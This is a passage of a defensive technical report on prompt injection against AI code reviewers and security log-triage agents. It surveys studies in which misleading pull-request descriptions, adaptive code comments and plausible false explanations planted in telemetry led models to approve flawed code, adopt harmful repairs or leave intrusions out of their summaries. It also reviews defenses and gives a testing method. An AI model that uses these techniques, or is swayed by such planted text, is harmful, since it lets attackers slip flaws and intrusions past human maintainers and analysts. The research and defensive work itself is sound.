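Liu and Gao repeated the comparison on seven new models and again found that false assurances changed verdicts more than false alarms did. If models merely became more or less willing to flag code, the two should have had similar effects. The experimenters supplied the false findings, but a contributor can also write text that resembles a scanner's report, and models in this experiment tended to accept the reassuring kind.

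### Persuasive descriptions of harmful changes

Other experiments used whole pull requests. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) reversed real security fixes, which restored the original flaws. It presented each change with 15 kinds of misleading description while keeping the code the same. The reviewers could search the project and read its files. Their instructions didn't mention security.

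Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to fool. Weaker models rejected less than 35% of the harmful changes when the description falsely claimed earlier approval or a need to stay compatible with other software, neither of which the reviewer could check from the project itself. Claims that the diff contradicted, such as a reference to tests that weren't there, were less effective. When a claim of earlier approval got a change past GLM-5, the same model rejected the same code more than 80% of the time under other descriptions.

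Melo and colleagues kept only the 1,062 of 2,250 pull requests that at least one of two small models had approved. Both models were among the eight reviewers tested, so their rejection rates are partly a result of that selection. The benchmark contains no harmless changes and no plain descriptions for comparison. The results show which claims persuade models more than others, but not how many flaws the models would have missed without those claims.

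Alexopoulos and colleagues did include plain descriptions, which named only the changed files. They reintroduced 33 known flaws into private copies of 20 real projects and submitted the changes to the Claude Code and CodeRabbit reviewers those projects used. With the plain descriptions, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. CodeRabbit's three approvals all resulted from a product bug that the researchers reported.

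Adding standard phrases that claimed authority or correctness almost never helped get a change approved. In 264 tests, the reviewer approved only one change it had previously rejected, and it rejected that change again in all five repeats. Sometimes the claims counted against the change. The reviewer approved one change with a plain description but rejected it when the description claimed a security improvement that the code contradicted.

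Four of the 33 changes passed review with a plain description. With descriptions written by a language model, 15 passed before any revision, and 32 had passed after revisions in response to the reviewer's objections. The persuasive text can therefore account for at most 28 approvals. When the researchers resubmitted the approved versions, Claude Code approved them again in 76% of repeats and CodeRabbit in 66%.

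Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that comments adapted to the reviewer's answers can succeed where fixed comments fail. They tested four AI flaw detectors on 125 cases in which a program might use an empty memory address and crash. Adapted comments got harmful code past each detector in more than 90% of cases. The detectors ran on older or smaller models, of which GPT-4o was the strongest. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 60 attempts changed the verdict, so some successes may have occurred because a detector's answers vary between runs.

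These results don't necessarily conflict with Thornton's. He tested a fixed set of comments, and the phrases that failed against Claude Code and CodeRabbit were also a fixed, standard set. The highest success rates come from attackers who could see a reviewer's objections and try again, so a fixed list of attacks is a weak test here too.

### Small harmful changes in large ones

AI reviewers also miss more bugs in larger diffs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, reports an odds ratio of 0.591 for finding a bug in a larger diff. At that ratio, a reviewer with a 50% chance of finding a bug would have about a 37% chance in the larger diff. Diffs that mixed several kinds of change, such as code, tests and settings, were also harder to review. Project size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for diff size.

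Cloudflare found a much steeper decline in detection, from nearly 100% of malicious scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes to only 12% to 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes, whether or not the scripts contained notices to AI. The large scripts often had a few harmful lines surrounded by ordinary software libraries. The researchers had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' limits, which may have cut the harmful lines from some, but they also report misses when the whole script fitted. Large and small scripts may also have contained different kinds of malicious code, so size may not explain the whole gap.

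A flaw's position in a file can also affect whether a model finds it. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) reports that models missed more flaws in larger files and more flaws near the end of a file, and that position appeared to matter more than size. The models tested are now old, and position may affect newer ones less.

Giving AI reviewers more of the surrounding code doesn't necessarily help. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compared AI reviews with problems that human reviewers had found, some of which could be understood only by reading unchanged code in the same file. Every model did worse on these problems when given the extra context, which should have made them easier to find. Like the accidental losses in log triage, these failures can happen without anyone trying to deceive the model.

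A contributor can also make a change sound larger than it is. Melo and colleagues tested descriptions that listed about ten harmless edits when the diff contained only the harmful ones. Most models noticed the mismatch, but Grok Code Fast rejected only about 15% of these changes. This tests whether a reviewer compares the description with the code, so it provides little evidence of how a reviewer would handle a large diff.

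### Remedies and the information they discard

The simplest remedy is to hide the contributor's text from the reviewer. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions from the 32 approved pull requests, the reviewers rejected 16 of them and gave an unclear verdict on 3. When the team also removed the commit messages and code comments, the reviewers rejected 12 of the remaining 16. The four that still passed were the ones that had passed with a plain description, so persuasive text no longer gave the attacker any advantage.

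But without a description of what a change is meant to do, a reviewer may be unable to tell a deliberate change in behavior from a mistake. Removing the description also removes evidence of an attack, as removing hostile text from logs does. Claude Code caught some harmful changes because they contradicted their descriptions.

Sources disagree about whether to remove code comments before AI review. Cloudflare recommends it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removing all comments because earlier research found that they help models detect flaws. Thornton also advises against it, citing a fall in DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%. That evidence is weak, since the model also detected 89% of flaws in code that never had comments, and Thornton's analysis treats the difference between that rate and 93% as possibly due to chance.

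Telling the reviewer to distrust comments preserves the information in them, but it has had mixed results. In Thornton's test, misleading comments caused 14 missed flaws without such a warning and 4 with one. Shahriar and colleagues found that similar instructions didn't stop their attack, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that they gave little protection against comments adapted to the detector.

Two other methods worked much better for Wu and Nita-Rotaru. In one, a separate model call analyzes the code with its comments removed, and the reviewer starts from that analysis when it reads the full version. In the other, a second model removes only comments that the visible code can't confirm. This would also remove a true comment about a safety check in another file, so the reviewer might raise a false alarm.

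Reviewers can also check each claim separately. Melo and colleagues recommend listing a description's claims and testing each against the diff, the rest of the project or independent evidence. Liu and Gao tried something similar with their analyzer's findings. A separate call checked each finding against the code, and the reviewer then saw which ones had failed. When false assurances were present, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs, and it didn't reduce accuracy when the findings were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. The instructions that did best in their early tests didn't work on new data.

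Thornton got the best results by giving models warnings from conventional scanners to verify. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models found 27 of 57 flaws they had previously missed. However, such scanners could find every flaw in the test, so the warnings may have given the models the answer. On real code, a scanner will miss some flaws, and Liu and Gao's results suggest that a model might too readily accept a scanner result that wrongly indicates the code is safe.

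Running the code provides evidence that a description can't change, but only if the tests cover the flaw. The harmful programs in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment built correctly and passed their projects' existing tests. A project could add a test for every security flaw it fixes, which should catch a change that brings the flaw back. If the contributor deletes the test in the same pull request, the deletion appears in the diff. Attacks may succeed less often than the published rates against reviewers that can run such tests, because Melo and colleagues gave their reviewers tools for reading and searching, and Alexopoulos and colleagues refused Claude Code's requests to run code.

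As an immediate measure, Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that projects could turn off AI security reviews for contributors they don't trust, because an approval may give maintainers false confidence. This would also remove a useful check, since the two reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 harmful changes when the descriptions were plain.

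## Designing a triage system that resists planted text

Hiding a contributor's text from AI code reviewers took away the attacker's advantage, and a SOC can try the same with text in its logs. It can also keep the text and limit its influence by labeling it, filtering it, requiring a fixed format for the model's answer, or restricting what other software does with that answer. These defenses apply in roughly that order as a record is processed.

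### Replacing the values that outsiders supply

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked and then defended AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026). These agents read telemetry to find the cause of a fault, then recommend a repair or carry it out. In the attack, an outsider sent requests that put text in the telemetry, giving a plausible but false explanation of a fault and suggesting a harmful repair.

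The researchers tested this on three demonstration applications, with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The agent adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials. GPT-4.1 in the more elaborate design still did so in 82.2% of its trials. Ten standard injection texts all failed, but the researchers tried each only three times, and only on the setup that was easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in about half of those runs. Canale saw a similar contrast in alert triage, where fixed commands had almost no effect but plausible explanations sometimes worked.

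The defense, AIOpsShield, replaces outsiders' text before the agent reads anything:

1. Before the agent goes into service, a program lists the application's public entry points, and the defenders add any it missed.
2. The program submits a unique marker word through each entry point, then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for it. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider can supply the value.
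3. A language model writes a template for each kind of record that contained the marker. The template separates the fixed wording from the changing values, names each value and flags those that outsiders supply. Software tests the template on records with random text in place of the marker, and the model tries again if any fail to match.
4. Once the agent is in service, software compares the records it requests with the templates and replaces each flagged value with a name and a number. The same value always gets the same number.

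The web server line from the start of this subject would reach the agent in roughly this form:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [05/Dec/2026:03:42:10 +0000] "GET Address#8 HTTP/1.1" 200 2326 "-" "Browser#42"
```

The agent can see when a request arrived, where it came from and how the server responded, but not any text the visitor supplied. Analysts can still read the original, because the software changes only the agent's copy.

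The setup produced 84, 12 and 132 templates for the three applications. When Pasquini and colleagues reran their attacks, none succeeded. Keeping text out of the prompt is a firmer protection than training a model to ignore commands, because text can't influence a model that never receives it.

The test was less independent than it looks because AIOpsShield found the fields containing outsiders' text with the same software that the attack used to reach them. The attack was therefore unlikely to find a field that the setup had missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders still have the advantage, because they can read their own source code and add entry points that an outsider wouldn't know about. They also advise checking the templates by hand and accept that some applications may log outsiders' text without a regular format. An update that changes the wording of a log message would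 presumably require repeating the setup.

### When the text is the evidence

AIOpsShield depends on the premise that text from users is rarely needed to diagnose a fault. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by giving an agent 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, three times each, without any attacks. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

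That test was unlikely to reveal a loss from using the shield. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time, with or without the shield. The 12 tasks also covered only two faults, a wrong network port and a missing database account. Neither fault involves text typed by an outsider, so replacing such text could hardly have hidden the cause.

In security work, however, the text a shield replaces may be the evidence, as when an attacker puts database commands in the requested address. After replacement, the attack might read "Address#9" and a harmless request "Address#8", and the agent could not tell them apart. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a proposal for investigating intrusions into cloud accounts, notes that file names, request parameters and browser labels in cloud logs all come from whoever sends the request. Providers rightly record them word for word. The proposal uses decoys, which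 are fake resources that only an intruder would touch, and a decoy that accepts new files gives the intruder more places to write. A shield would remove much of the text that such a decoy is meant to collect.

An agent could still detect some attacks. Because each value keeps its number, the agent could notice 500 different usernames arriving from one address, which suggests password guessing. The record of the stolen-password login from the earlier example would probably stay intact. The server writes "Accepted password for backup-admin" only if that account exists, so an invented marker word would never have appeared in such a record, and the setup would not have flagged the username. The agent would mainly miss attacks that an analyst recognizes by their wording.

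A SOC could reduce those losses by running the SIEM's rules on the original text first and passing the result to the agent, which would then read "Address#9, matches the rule for database commands". Dai and Guerra-Manzanares did something similar when they set indicators of compromise aside before filtering, and their models then found nearly all of them. But a rule matches only what its writer anticipated, so a new kind of attack would reach the agent as a number with nothing to mark it as suspicious. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems in SOCs, but they tested neither the attack nor the shield there.

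*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes that software write telemetry for AI agents in a fixed structure that keeps outside text separate from everything else. The records would also state what the monitoring covered, so that an agent could distinguish a quiet machine from one that nobody was watching. This would help with the mistake Tsegai and colleagues found, where agents took an empty search as a sign that nothing had happened. But a SOC collects logs from many vendors' products and can't rewrite most of them.

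### Marking the text as untrusted

Markers keep the evidence and label its source for the model, and they add only a few tokens per record. David C cites work by Microsoft in which several ways of marking data made injection harder, and notes that even simple tags around outside content can help. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, markers and a warning cut the average attack success rate by about a third.

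Marking works best against text that a model might mistake for an instruction. It does less against false statements of fact, such as the explanations in Canale's experiment. More specific marking might do better. For example, telling the model that a browser label contains whatever the sender typed would give it a reason not to accept the label as proof of approved maintenance. No one appears to have tested this kind of marking on log triage.

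### Filters that look for planted text

A filter blocks records that seem to contain planted text and lets the rest through. Pasquini and colleagues used three detectors to check every line before their agents read it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 never raised an alarm, so they missed every planted explanation. DataSentinel, which its developers trained against attackers who adapt, caught 15% and raised no false alarms. Shah's tests of commercial products on cloud logs gave similarly poor results.

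Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) report a much higher detection rate in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. Their filter is a language model instructed to pass records that describe an attack and block records that contain directions for the model. They tested it on 200 hostile texts in log formats and 1,000 harmless log lines. The model recognized 25% of the hostile texts without the filter, while the system with the filter caught 94.5% and blocked one harmless line.

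The choice of test texts probably explains most of the gap between 94.5% and 15%. Koutidis and colleagues took their texts from public collections that researchers use to check whether chatbots will help with something harmful, and disguised 50 of them. A request for help with a crime stands out in a web server's log, but a false explanation of a fault looks as if it belongs there. The test didn't include plausible explanations, so the 94.5% is a poor guide to how the filter would handle them.

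The filter is also slow. The median time per record rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds, because a record that passes needs three model calls in a row (one to check the input, one to analyze it and one to check the answer). At that speed, a single machine like the one Koutidis and colleagues used would take about four hours to process the 1,010 daily alarms in the earlier example, and 164 days to process the million events behind them. They tried to save time by using a smaller model to select which records needed the full check. The median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the detection rate fell to 58%. Sending every record the small model labeled harmless to the full filter restored the detection rate but eliminated the time saving.

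Adding a short program with no language model worked better. It reversed the four disguises that the researchers had used, such as letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones, and caught all 50 disguised texts with no false alarms. That is a good reason to normalize text before a model reads it, though the program knew in advance which disguises to expect. Lists of forbidden phrases have a similar limit, and David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

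How a system handles blocked records matters as much as its detection rate. In the design by Koutidis and colleagues, the filter returns a standard refusal and the main model never reads the record. But a record with planted text probably comes from an attacker and may be the decisive event. If the system drops it, the summary will omit that event even though the filter correctly detected the text. Sending every blocked record to an analyst avoids this. At one false alarm per 1,000 records, this would add about one item a day if the filter read only a queue of 1,010 alarms, but about 1,000 a day if it read the full log.

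### How well current models resist

Records that pass the filter reach the model, and developers have trained recent models to resist planted text. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks that came directly from a user and 97.13% of attacks planted in outside content, so about one planted attack in 35 succeeded.

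Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better still in one setting. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios where an agent used a web browser through Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described its Mythos 5.1 model as its most robust yet on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

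A model's resistance to planted text depends on the setting and the number of attempts, so a single figure can mislead. VentureBeat compared several results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would have produced at least one success 98% of the time. The slower rise suggests that some attacks almost always failed while others succeeded easily.

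People who can adapt their attacks find more weaknesses than a fixed test does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, helped analyze a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they succeeded at least once against all 13 leading models. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't consistently more resistant, so a team can't assume that a model chosen for its general ability will resist attacks. Attacks that worked on resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was less common.

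None of these figures comes from log triage. They mostly count harmful actions, such as running a program or sending data to an outsider. A model could score perfectly and still be misled by a false explanation or leave an intrusion out of a summary. The contest's paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, highlights attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final answer, which is usually all that a user sees. An analyst who reads only the summary would likewise see no sign of such an attack.

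It is a mistake to multiply the failure rates of the filter and the model, because both may fail on the same texts. Suppose a filter misses 10% of planted texts, and a model with no filter follows 10%. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks succeed. If they fail on the same texts, 10% succeed. Results from Pasquini and colleagues suggest the worse case is more likely, because the plausible explanations that fooled the agents were also the ones the detectors missed.

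### Forcing the answer into fixed fields

Structured output limits what the model can write, whatever it has read. The largest measured effect comes from Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a Black Hat Asia 2026 talk about agents that search a computer for traces of an intrusion. Nakajima planted text meant to make the agent report that it had found nothing, then asked for the same investigation in four ways. In the strictest, the agent had to fill in set fields for a verdict, a confidence level, reasons, indicators and notable findings. Each figure is the share of 50 trials in which the attack succeeded.

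| Request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set fields | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

The attack's success rate against Qwen3 ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how the analyst worded the request. Across the four models, the average rate was 3% when the request asked for set fields and between 47% and 75.5% with looser requests. Nakajima says the strict format brings the rate to about zero, but it was 12% for gpt-oss-120B. Zero successes in 50 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

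We can't attribute all of the resistance to the format, because the strict request also gave the model a role, set out two steps and listed the kinds of suspicious activity to look for. The casual request was for a single sentence with perhaps one reason. A model with a list of things to check might have resisted the planted text even if it could answer freely. Looser requests also weren't always worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted every attack when the request was casual, but a third of the attacks succeeded when the request was for a brief review.

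Pandey and Bhujang's results for gpt-4o-mini were less encouraging. Fixed outputs did best on average, but false claims of authority changed more labels with fixed outputs than with markers and a warning alone. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Nakajima's planted text was an instruction to give a particular reply, and a form with set fields leaves little room for that. A false claim of authority targets the model's judgment instead, which a fixed format doesn't control. If the claim leads the model to treat the activity as approved, the model can enter "benign" in the correct field, and the answer will look normal.

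The forms also differed in content. Nakajima's required reasons and indicators, so the model had to find support for its verdict in the records. Pandey and Bhujang's labeling task required only a choice from a short list, which a model can make without citing evidence. Their comparison was also stricter, because the model was asked for a label even without structured output, while Nakajima compared a detailed form with open conversation.

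A sensible triage form would therefore ask for record numbers and evidence as well as a label. Putting the evidence first might help, because a model writes its answer in order and would write a verdict in the first field before giving any reasons. Neither study tested the order of the fields.

### Checking the answer against the records

Ordinary software can also check set fields. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes defensive agents whose reports must pass fixed checks before the system acts on them. One check requires every target in a report, such as an address or a machine, to appear in the telemetry the agent received. This would catch an address the model invented.

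It would not catch the false addresses in LevelBlue's demonstrations unless the software also ignored every field that outsiders can fill. AIOpsShield's marker test could identify those fields, even in a SOC that wanted to keep the text in them.

Software can also detect some omissions. If the model receives 40 alerts, the form can require 40 entries, each with a record number and a verdict, and the software can reject an answer with 39. The model could still call an intrusion harmless, but it couldn't leave out the alert unnoticed. This works for a short list of alerts, but not for a summary of a million events, which has to omit most of them.

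Other kinds of telemetry offer a check on what a log claims. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes extracting comparable descriptions from metrics, traces and logs and measuring how much they disagree. In the survey's notation, the evidence is consistent if

d(φ_m, φ_t, φ_ℓ) ≤ δ,

where φ_m, φ_t and φ_ℓ are the descriptions from metrics, traces and logs, d measures the disagreement between them, and δ is the most disagreement that the team will accept. The team sets δ on clean data before it tests any attacks. Suppose a log entry explains a burst of outgoing traffic as a scheduled backup. If the backup server's own counters show no activity that night, the sources disagree, and the system should not accept the explanation.

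The survey presents this as a proposal and warns that several sources can agree and still be wrong. An intruder who runs a real backup during the theft would pass the check. Ordinary faults and delays also make sources disagree, so a small δ would send many harmless cases to analysts.

### Separating the model that reads from the software that acts

The defenses so far make planted text less likely to change an answer. Restricting the model's powers limits the damage when those defenses fail. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person. Anyone on the internet can write to a web server's log, so by this rule a model that reads the log should have no power to change anything.

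Guidance from ASD's ACSC (the Australian Cyber Security Centre) and its foreign partners applies the same idea to systems with several agents. It recommends separate roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In a SOC, the reader, a model with no tools, would receive raw records and fill in a form. Another component would see only the form and use it to search for more records or propose a response. Any search results would go back to the reader, because they also contain outsiders' text.

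The boundary holds only if the form can't carry planted text across it. In Tenet's test of Sentry, one agent's findings passed planted text along. A safer form would contain only numbers, record identifiers and labels from a fixed list. The component that acts would then lack the details needed to understand an unusual case, so a person would have to open the original record whenever the labels don't fit.

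A response system also needs limits on its actions. In the design by Koutidis and colleagues, the model can only choose from six kinds of action, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user account, and supply the target. It can't write commands. Separate software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then builds the command from a template and checks it for forbidden programs and characters.

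The researchers tested this with 54 alerts from three staged attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. None of them ran, because every action needed a person's approval and nobody gave it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if the actions ran automatically, but the proposals themselves are informative:

- For password guessing, all 36 proposed actions would have blocked the attacker's address, which was correct.
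- For a program that gave an outsider control of the machine, the model proposed one action, with the wrong target. The format check would have rejected it.
- For misuse of a valid account, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

A list of permitted actions doesn't ensure that the chosen action is the right one. In the last group, every proposal was allowed and correctly formatted, but an intruder with a stolen password could have returned from another address. A format check also can't establish whether an address belongs to an attacker or a customer, so blocking the wrong one could still cut off legitimate users.

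Limiting an agent's actions also doesn't stop it from leaving an intrusion out of its summary. Nakajima notes that giving a forensic agent a more restricted role would prevent it from misusing powerful tools, but not from hiding findings or misdirecting an investigation. Least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a job requires, protects the systems the agent could change, but analysts need other safeguards to get an accurate account of what happened.

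### Alerts that the model cannot close

That protection has to come from something planted text can't influence. One option is a fixed rule that sends every administrator login from outside the company to an analyst, however the model classifies it. The stolen backup-admin login would then reach a person even if the model labeled it routine. If such logins occur five times a day, the analyst reads about 25 alarms instead of the 20 the model would pass on alone.

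StateFence used rules of this kind to override its model, and it did well on the scenarios its developers had written the rules for. Rules can't cover everything, but they suit events that are rare, serious and easy to define, such as a new administrator account or someone switching off logging. The rules should read fields that the organization's own systems fill in, because an attacker could manipulate a rule that depends on the browser label just as they could manipulate the model.

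A stricter policy would let the model sort alerts but never close them. In the earlier example, the 990 alarms that the model would have dismissed would stay in the queue. At one minute each, reviewing them would take an analyst more than 16 hours a day, and the team would soon stop reading the bottom of the list.

Between these extremes, a system can close an alert only when something besides the model's opinion supports closing it. A record of approved maintenance would count if outsiders can't write to the system it comes from, but an explanation inside the alert would not. The improved system by Tsegai and colleagues followed a similar policy and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. At that rate, the company with 1,010 daily alarms would have about 186 to read, which is far more than 20.

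If the model chooses which alerts need a person, planted text that makes it label an event harmless will also keep that alert from human review. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when human approval is necessary. They also recommend that systems stop and consult a person when the situation is uncertain. A timeout, a refusal or a half-finished form should therefore leave the alert open.

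### What official guidance recommends

Government guidance concentrates on limiting what a manipulated model can do. David C notes that OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. In his advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, he trusts safeguards that don't depend on a language model more than attempts to keep hostile text away from one, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

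He also recommends recording the model's tool calls and its full inputs and outputs. Attackers usually need several attempts to get their wording right, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Investigators would need the same records to confirm that planted text had caused a failure. But the organization then stores another copy of any sensitive data in its logs.

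On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend separate roles and human approval. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them, which protects the evidence if an agent goes wrong. They recommend filters for planted text too, but say that such controls only partly reduce the risk.

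NIST's advice is mainly about testing. In an earlier post on agent hijacking, CAISI advised evaluators to keep adapting their attacks, because a system that resists every known attack may fail against a new one. The contest results support this. None of the agencies publishes figures for how much its recommendations reduce successful attacks or lost events.

The joint guidance recommends using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive matters, which is hard to reconcile with current practice in SOCs. An agent that drafts a summary for an analyst who also sees the alerts might meet that standard. But an agent that closes alerts without review determines which possible intrusions nobody will examine, and Microsoft's triage agent already resolves the alerts it classifies as false alarms.

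## Testing a deployment for lost events

Before relying on a triage system, a security team can measure the share of decisive events the system loses. The team inserts known events into ordinary logs, runs the logs through the whole pipeline, and counts how many of the events reach an analyst.

The team should decide before the test what result would be good enough. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises buyers of AI security tools to consider whether a tool improves security overall, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. The natural comparison is the team's current process on the same events. If analysts now leave half their alerts unopened, a system that loses a third of decisive events could still be an improvement.

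### Where the events come from

Past incidents make the best test cases, because they happened on the organization's own systems and investigators have already identified which records revealed the attacker. Most teams will run out of them quickly. The supercomputing center described earlier had forensic reports on only 11 successful attacks from about five years. Past incidents also include only the intrusions that somebody discovered, which were probably easier to notice.

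Public datasets can supply more test cases. Anand and colleagues released 51 labeled scenarios, 25 recorded on their own virtual machines and 26 taken from OpTC, a public dataset from the US defense research agency DARPA. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recordings from a collection of eight staged scenarios. *Secops-es-benchmark* places five real but non-destructive intrusions in genuine production logs.

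A model may recognize a public incident from its training data. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for incident analysis, reduced this risk by rewording its scenario descriptions and adding tasks published after the models' training ended. A team can also change the names, addresses and dates, as Chona and colleagues did for their open hunts.

For each case, the testers write down the decisive records, the severity the event deserves and the facts a summary must mention before the first run. They keep these answers where the system can't search for them.

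### Hiding the events in normal logs

Testers should start with real logs from the organization, at their usual volume, because a model that finds an attack among a few hundred records may never receive the attack records when there are a million. They then insert the records of the attack, with times, usernames and addresses changed to match the surrounding logs.

An inserted record can be recognizable as fake if the records around it don't match. For example, a computer normally looks up a named site's address before connecting to it, so a connection with no lookup seems odd. *Introducing EvidenceForge* presents a free program from Cisco Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco. To keep records consistent, the program describes each event once, then writes matching records in more than 20 log formats, including the lookups and logins that must come first. It also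 adds harmless activity that looks suspicious, and produces a separate file listing what the attacker did. If no sensor covers part of the simulated network, the logs have the same gap.

Cisco Talos says that no purely synthetic dataset will fool an experienced analyst every time, and recommends the program for training and testing, not as a substitute for production logs. But privacy rules restrict the use of real logs, and Cisco Talos considers the OpTC dataset so heavily anonymized that its records are only generic descriptions of events.

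A team can check whether the insertion method gives the attacks away by inserting harmless records the same way. If the system flags those as often as the attacks, it is probably reacting to the insertion. An analyst should also review any alarms about the background logs before the team counts them as false, since a real day's logs could contain a real intrusion.

### Scoring each stage

The combined logs should enter a separate copy of the SIEM and pass through the same filters, searches and prompts as live data. Pasting them into the model's prompt would skip the stages where many events disappear. The copy must not be able to block addresses or suspend accounts.

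Suppose the team tests 300 decisive events and follows each one through the pipeline:

| Stage | Events arriving | Share that pass | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filters keep the record | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| The search retrieves it | 285 | 80% | 228 |
| The summary mentions it | 228 | 90% | 205 |

Together the stages keep 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 68% of the events, so the system loses almost a third of them even though each stage keeps at least 80% of the events that reach it. Improving the search would help more than improving the summarizer. A perfect summarizer would raise the total only to 76%, while a search that retrieved 95% of the events would raise it to 81%.

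Each percentage must refer to the events that reached that stage. If the team tests the stages on different events, multiplying the percentages can give the wrong total, because the events that are hard to retrieve may also be the ones the model tends to leave out.

Two further checks apply to the events that the summary mentions. The first is whether the system rates each event as serious enough for an analyst to act on, so a slightly wrong severity needn't count as a loss. The second is whether it cites the record that proves the event. If the system rates 90% of the mentioned events correctly and cites the right record for 95% of those, only about 58% of the original events reach the analyst in usable form.

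Software can do most of this scoring by following record numbers from stage to stage. It is harder to check whether a summary mentions an event, because the wording varies, so a person or a second model has to read the summary. That reader answers a specific question, such as "Does this summary report the backup-admin login?", and models are better at answering such questions than at noticing omissions they weren't told to look for.

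The pipeline also has to log its own searches. Tsegai and colleagues' test program separates searches that failed with an error from searches that ran and found nothing, because the two need different fixes. Their records show why their improved system missed the one attack it did in a second scenario. The search looked for a web address that appeared only once, so it returned only the original alert, and three model roles then agreed on the wrong verdict. Without these records, the team might have blamed the model's judgment.

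A system could pass all these checks by reporting everything, so the results should include the number of harmless alerts sent to analysts. *NetInjectBench* has a similar safeguard, a set of ten configuration changes that a manager had properly approved. A defense that banned all such changes reduced unsafe actions to 5% but also blocked the ten approved ones.

### Clean, inert and planted versions

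To separate accidental losses from losses an attacker causes, the team runs every case three times:

- with no extra text
- with harmless text added to a field that an outsider can fill in
- with a sample of planted text from a public benchmark, in the same field and of about the same length

The test includes harmless text because any long value can change the result. The SIEM may cut it short, the search may rank the record differently, or the model may have less room for other records. If the same events go missing with both the harmless and the planted text, the planted wording probably made no difference.

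Suppose the system loses 95 of the 300 events in the clean version, as in the table. Of the other 205, it loses 8 with the harmless text and 45 with the planted text. If it also loses the original 95 in the planted version, the total is 140, and a careless team would report an attack success rate of 47%. The wording accounts for only about 37 losses (45 minus 8), or 18% of the 205 events that the system would otherwise have kept. The team should also count any events that the system loses in the clean version but reports in the planted one, since hostile text sometimes makes an event more noticeable.

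The team can use existing attack text, sampled from Shah's benchmark or from *NetInjectBench*, which has 40 blunt attacks and 40 more plausible ones. The attacks in both are designed to make an agent take a harmful action rather than to hide an event, so a low loss rate on them is weak evidence that an attempt to hide an event would fail. Pandey and Bhujang's test material is more relevant because it targets labels and summaries. The team should score what happened to the decisive event and use the real model, because simulated analysts have been poor predictors of real ones.

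### How many events are enough

A test with no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the system misses a share *p* of events, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Events tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
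|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

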